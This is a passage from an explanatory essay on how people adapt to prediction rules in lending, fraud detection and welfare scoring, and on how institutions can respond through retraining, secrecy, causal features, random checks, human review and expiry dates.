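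In the example of the four callers in Nairobi, two could change their habits, and the first rule paid 10 shillings a call. Refitting the rule to their new habits lowers this weight to 5 shillings. The two callers then make fewer extra calls, so the next fits give 8, 6.1 and 7.3, and the weight settles at about 6.8. This stable rule has a typical error of 56 shillings, compared with 100 for the first rule. The manipulation-aware method directly finds the optimal weight of 5.9, which has a typical error of 54. Retraining does almost as well here without anyone having to measure how easily people can change their habits, but the app makes larger errors while the weight is settling.

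Reducing a rule's prediction error can hurt some of the people it applies to. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that if the bank predicted a 50% risk for everyone, half of the borrowers would have a 70% chance of defaulting and the rest a 30% chance. Each point the bank raises or lowers a prediction moves the true risk a fifth of a point in the same direction. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which match the true risks they produce. The optimal predictions, which have the smallest average squared error, are 83% and 17%, although they produce true risks of 77% and 23%. The error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because outcomes become easier to predict, but more of the risky borrowers default.

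### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable rule if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

where *ε* is how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit, *γ* is how sharply the error curves upwards around the best fit, and *β* limits how strongly the slope of the error reacts to a change in the rule or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

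For example, suppose a lender refits its cutoff score every year. The best cutoff would be 10 if nobody adapted, but applicants raise their scores by *e* points for every point of the current cutoff, so

new cutoff = 10 + *e* × last cutoff

If the lender measures error by squared distance, *γ* and *β* are equal and the condition is that *e* is below 1. With *e* = 0.5 the cutoff approaches 20, and with *e* = 1.2 it diverges.

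This assumes that people respond only to the current rule. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study cases where earlier rules still matter. An applicant who opened extra credit accounts to satisfy last year's rule may still have them, and some people hear about a new rule later than others. In their simplest example, the last round's data push the next round's up by as much as the current rule does. The lender's equation then becomes

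new cutoff = 10 + 2*e* × last cutoff

and the cutoff settles only if *e* is below 0.5.

| Round | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.2 | *e* = 0.5, earlier changes persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 30 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 40 |
| Eventually | 20 | No limit | No limit |

A real cutoff can't rise forever, because at some point reaching it costs more than the loan is worth. But by then the lender may have made life much harder for honest applicants.

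Retraining can also make a model swing back and forth. For example, fraudsters might drop a sign that a bank's model looks for, then return to it once the retrained model ignores it. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which retraining alternates forever between two opposite predictions, although a fixed prediction halfway between them would do best. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that a cutoff can oscillate if some people never adapt and everyone else either moves exactly to the cutoff or stays put. If people aim a little too high or too low, as they probably do in reality, stable cutoffs exist again.

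The evidence on whether retraining settles comes mostly from simulations. Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 borrowers and assumed they could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but not when they were easy to change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. An institution is unlikely to know *ε* in advance, but it can compare successive versions of its rule. If the changes get smaller each time, retraining is probably settling. A rule can also be stable because no informative sign is left, so the institution still has to measure the rule's accuracy.

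### Secrecy

The best evidence for keeping a rule secret is the Nairobi experiment, where disclosing the standard rule raised its typical error by 23%. But a secret rule may not stay secret. In Germany, a volunteer project collected data from the public to work out the formula behind the Schufa credit score.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* explains how secrecy can also harm the institution that relies on it. Suppose applicants with a natural score of 50 or more repay their loans, and anyone can profitably inflate their score by up to 20 points. A lender that expects this sets the cutoff at 70. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who started at 50 or above reaches it and nobody else does, so every decision is correct. If it hides the cutoff, an applicant who starts at 60 may guess it is 65, stop there and get rejected. Another who starts at 55 may guess 80 and not try.

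The researchers call the resulting loss the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error when people guess the rule − error when people know it

In a simulation based on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform, applicants had to infer the lending rule from a limited number of earlier decisions. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had few examples, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed if they had known the rule were rejected. People with few connections on the platform would have fewer examples to learn from, so secrecy would hurt them most.

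These results depend on simulated behaviour, and "qualified" meant having a good risk rating from Prosper rather than having repaid a loan. Hiding a rule can also reduce its errors, because people's wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the rule's own mistakes. The Nairobi results, unlike the simulated ones, favour secrecy, as even the manipulation-aware rule was more accurate when hidden. One likely reason is that the app had no threshold that deserving people had to reach.

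Keeping a test's rules secret makes more sense when honest people can pass without doing anything special. Cardholders, for example, can buy groceries without knowing their bank's fraud rules. But if a lender deliberately raises its requirements, loan applicants need to know what they are.

People also have a claim to an explanation, whether or not the proxy is accurate. Without reasons, a rejected applicant can't correct a mistake in the records or object to an unfair rule. American credit regulation, for example, entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons.

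However, explaining a decision can show people how to game the rule, and the advice may then stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary company that tells rejected software engineers either to get a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree teaches them something, but free tools can generate GitHub activity automatically. If many applicants use these tools, the company's next model will learn to ignore the activity, and applicants who followed that advice will be rejected again. The researchers recommend that explanations suggest only changes that would make a person better qualified. This gives applicants useful advice without revealing every sign the rule uses, but it doesn't tell them everything that counted against them.

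### Features that cause the outcome

König and colleagues' advice works because a degree can make someone a better engineer. The same idea can guide the choice of features. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) give the example of an insurer that prices cars by their safety features and colour, both of which correlate with claims. Adding safety features to lower the premium is improvement because it also makes a claim less likely, while choosing a different colour is gaming because it only lowers the premium.

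Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a rule based only on causes of the outcome can be perfectly accurate after people adapt. Suppose a borrower repays if their income plus help from relatives comes to at least €30,000 a year, and the lender sees only the income. Relatives give between nothing and €10,000, so the outcome is uncertain for incomes between €20,000 and €30,000. A lender that requires an income of €30,000 never lends to anyone who will default. If everyone in the uncertain range can earn the difference and finds the loan worth the effort, the lender doesn't lose any good borrowers either. The rule also stays accurate if people become more eager for loans, because they can pass only by earning more.

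The proof requires the uncertain range to be limited and people to be able to move beyond it. If hidden factors matter at every income, a causal rule will make mistakes, but Góis and colleagues show that its expected error has an upper limit, which depends on how much uncertainty the hidden factors create. A rule that also uses non-causal signs has no such limit, because people can change those signs until they mean almost nothing.

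The causal rule's error is limited, but if people adapt only a little, the other signs still carry information and the lender loses accuracy by discarding them. In Góis and colleagues' simulations, the best rule completely ignored the non-causal sign only when people were willing to spend enough on changing their features. Most of their tests used artificial data.

An institution can keep some signs that don't cause the outcome. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of goals people might have, an institution that uses both causes and effects of the outcome does at least as well as one that uses only causes, provided people can't manipulate those effects directly or through other signs. Facebook's use of neighbouring accounts relies on a similar idea.

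Causal features can still fail for several reasons:

- People may change the record instead of the fact. Income causes repayment, but a false payslip doesn't.
- The improvement may be temporary. Kühne and colleagues cite research on insurers that monitor drivers for a limited period to set their premiums. Drivers behaved differently while the insurer was watching, which made the predictions worse.
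- The institution may not know what the causes are, and finding out can be hard.
- The useful signs may all be effects. A fighter carries a rifle because he is a fighter, and a rifle doesn't make a farmer one. When an institution is looking for members of a hidden group, it usually has to look for effects that are expensive to hide.

### Stricter rules

An institution can also ask for more of the same sign, such as a higher credit score or more documents. This stops people who can afford only a small manipulation. However, qualified people who fall just short of the new bar must now pay to prove themselves or be rejected. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden:

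social burden = average cost for a qualified person to reach the bar

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that when people can game a rule but not improve, gaining accuracy places a greater burden on qualified people. Any rule that is more accurate after people adapt than the rule that would be best if no one adapted also makes it harder for qualified people to be accepted. The proof assumes that the better the outcome a set of features suggests, the harder those features are to acquire.

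Raising the bar can burden some qualified people more than others. Suppose two borrowers would both repay, but one has a score of 65 and the other 50. With a bar of 60, the first needs no extra points and the second needs 10. With a bar of 70, they need 5 and 20, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 15.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The gap grew faster if each extra point was also harder for Black borrowers to gain, which the researchers consider plausible because of differences in wages. They assumed how hard points were to gain and didn't observe anyone raising a score, so the data show who would need to gain more points but not how hard that would be.

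A stricter rule can benefit the people it inconveniences. Góis and colleagues point out that someone who games their way into a home loan may later default and lose the home. If false approvals harm applicants enough, a rule that prevents them can leave applicants better off on average, provided it uses features that people can really improve. This doesn't help a qualified borrower who has to do more to meet the stricter standard.

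### People who copy or misjudge

Most of this theory assumes that people know the rule and calculate the best response. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this assumption tends to produce the harshest rules. If everyone who can profitably reach the bar does so, the institution has to set it very high, but a lower bar is enough if many people don't bother or miscalculate.

They also argue that the assumption doesn't match the evidence. If it held, everyone just below a cutoff would have moved up, leaving a gap in the scores there. American credit scores from 2003 had no visible gap at 620, a common cutoff for the best loans, though lenders may have used different cutoffs. Colombia's poverty scores did have a sharp step, but officials there knew the formula and could enter the answers themselves.

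*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes an institution can make if it assumes that people calculate perfectly. It may raise its bar to stop manipulation that never happens, and so reject honest people ("over-defense"). It may also prepare for small manipulations when people who are afraid of rejection make larger ones ("under-defense"). The first mistake calls for a lower bar and the second for a stronger defence, so an institution has to observe how people respond before it decides how to correct the rule.

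People may also copy whatever seems to work for others. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model this with populations of lenders and applicants, in which strategies spread if they do better than average. Moderate lenders accept all good applicants but can't detect false information. Strict lenders can detect it but reject good applicants who make no extra effort. Bad applicants can either fake their information with little effort or improve with more.

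When half of the applicants were good, every starting point the researchers tried led to the same result. All lenders became strict, good applicants paid for unnecessary effort, and bad applicants kept faking. Moderate lenders could survive only if the share of good applicants was above

loss from a bad loan / (loss from a bad loan + gain from a good loan)

With the model's values of 50 for the loss and 10 for the gain, this share is 83%. Even then, the bad applicants kept faking, and the moderate lenders accepted them.

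The outcome changed when moderate lenders could detect false information. From 96% of the starting points, lenders became moderate, good applicants no longer had to make an extra effort, and bad applicants improved. When strict lenders instead told rejected applicants how to improve, bad applicants did so from most starting points, but good applicants still had to make an extra effort. Couto and colleagues also found that faster retraining can cause gaming to prevail. These results come from a model with invented payoffs, but they suggest that a lender with money to spend should consider checking documents before it makes its standards stricter.

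### Random checks

A fraudster can learn to avoid a sign, but can't avoid a check that chooses people at random. Suppose an institution investigates a share *q* of all cases, whatever signs they show. A person who cheats gains *G* if nobody checks and loses *L* otherwise. Cheating pays on average if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

so the institution has to check at least a share *G*/(*G* + *L*) to remove the incentive. If a false claim brings €500 and discovery costs the claimant €4,500, checking one case in ten is enough. If discovery costs only €50, the institution would have to check 91% of cases. Random checks are therefore a weak deterrent against someone who runs thousands of fake accounts and loses only one when a check succeeds.

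The same checks can serve as an audit sample, and they can also cover the people who apply a rule. In Colombia, an independent team could have revisited randomly selected households and compared the answers. This would very likely have caught an official who had invented thousands of answers.

The main objection to random checks, as with audits, is that most of the people checked have done nothing wrong. Such checks are acceptable for a quick look at a receipt but not for a search of someone's home. They also don't help if investigators can't establish the truth.

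Another approach is to make the decision partly random. Suppose a loan is worth €500 to an applicant and raising their score costs €30 per point. With a fixed cutoff of 70, anyone up to 16 points short has a reason to game the score. If the chance of approval rises gradually from zero at a score of 60 to 100% at 80, each point adds five percentage points, worth €25. That is less than the point costs, so applicants no longer have a financial reason to game the score. But two applicants with the same score can then get different answers, which is hard to justify to the one who is rejected. The lender also accepts some applicants it considers less likely to repay than others it rejects.

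### A closer look instead of a final decision

None of these methods makes a proxy reliable forever, so it also matters what happens to the people the rule flags. In the worked example from the first section, the rule eventually flagged 20 targets and 198 other people. Closing every flagged account would therefore remove the accounts of 198 innocent people. Investigating each case first would reduce that number to about four if the investigation wrongly confirmed 2% of innocent people. Investigations also provide ground truth about the flagged cases, but they don't help find the 80 targets the rule misses.

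The closer look has to use different evidence. In Uruzgan, the drone crew watched the vehicles for hours but looked for the same signs that had made the vehicles suspicious. The later near-certainty standard for strikes was better in this respect because it required positive identification. A reviewer who sees only a score and has a minute for each case will probably approve most of what the software suggests.

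Some laws already limit automatic decisions. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

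### Expiry and withdrawal

An expiry date forces an institution to show that a proxy still works before continuing to use it. Colombia began scoring households in 1994, the step in the scores at 47 appeared in 1998, and the government replaced the score in 2003. A three-year limit would have required reviews in 1997 and 2000, and a simple chart of the scores would have revealed the problem by the second review.

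The institution should decide in advance what result would end the rule, since officials who have come to depend on it will be tempted to excuse a bad audit. One possible standard compares the benefit *B* of flagging a target with the harm *H* of flagging anyone else. Acting on a flag does more good than harm only if

precision > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

For example, stopping a fraudulent remote purchase saves £132, the British average for 2025. If blocking a genuine customer does £10 of harm, the rule needs a precision of at least 7%. If it does £20 of harm, the rule needs 13%. The blocking rule in the earlier payment example, whose precision had fallen to 8%, would be precise enough at £10 but not at £20. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the rule needs a precision of 95%.

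Some regulations require parts of this. American lenders that use an applicant's age in a credit scoring system must periodically revalidate the system and adjust it as necessary to keep it predictive. The EU's 2024 AI Act, which takes effect in stages, covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. A provider that has reason to think its creditworthiness system breaks the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Neither regulation sets a fixed expiry date for these systems.

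The main risk of withdrawing a rule is that it may have been a deterrent. Few criminals now make counterfeit cards, but many more might if banks stopped checking chips. An institution can test this first by announcing an exemption in a few regions. If the harm from a wrong decision is severe and nobody can measure the rule's accuracy, the institution should stop acting on the proxy before it looks for better evidence.

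### Choosing a response

The table matches common kinds of failure with the responses that seem most suitable.

| Kind of failure | Cost of a wrong decision | Ground truth | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters drop a sign | Usually small and reversible | Arrives within days or weeks | Retrain often, keep the details secret and let a few blocked payments through at random |
| Applicants inflate a score | A lost loan or benefit, or money paid to the wrong person | Available from documents, visits or later repayment | Check for false information, use features that cause the outcome and tell people how to qualify |
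| Officials falsify records | Benefits go to the wrong households | Available from independent visits | Check officials' work at random and replace the rule if the audit fails |
| Writers switch to substitute words | Lost speech, or harmful posts that stay up | Reviewers often disagree | Use words only to select posts for review and give each listed word an expiry date |
| Honest people pick up the sign, as with chatbot vocabulary | A false accusation | Rarely available for a single text | Stop using the sign against individuals and keep it for estimates across many texts |
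| Fighters hide a sign that many civilians show | Death | Rarely available, and a strike may destroy it | Do not attack on the sign alone, and require independent identification |
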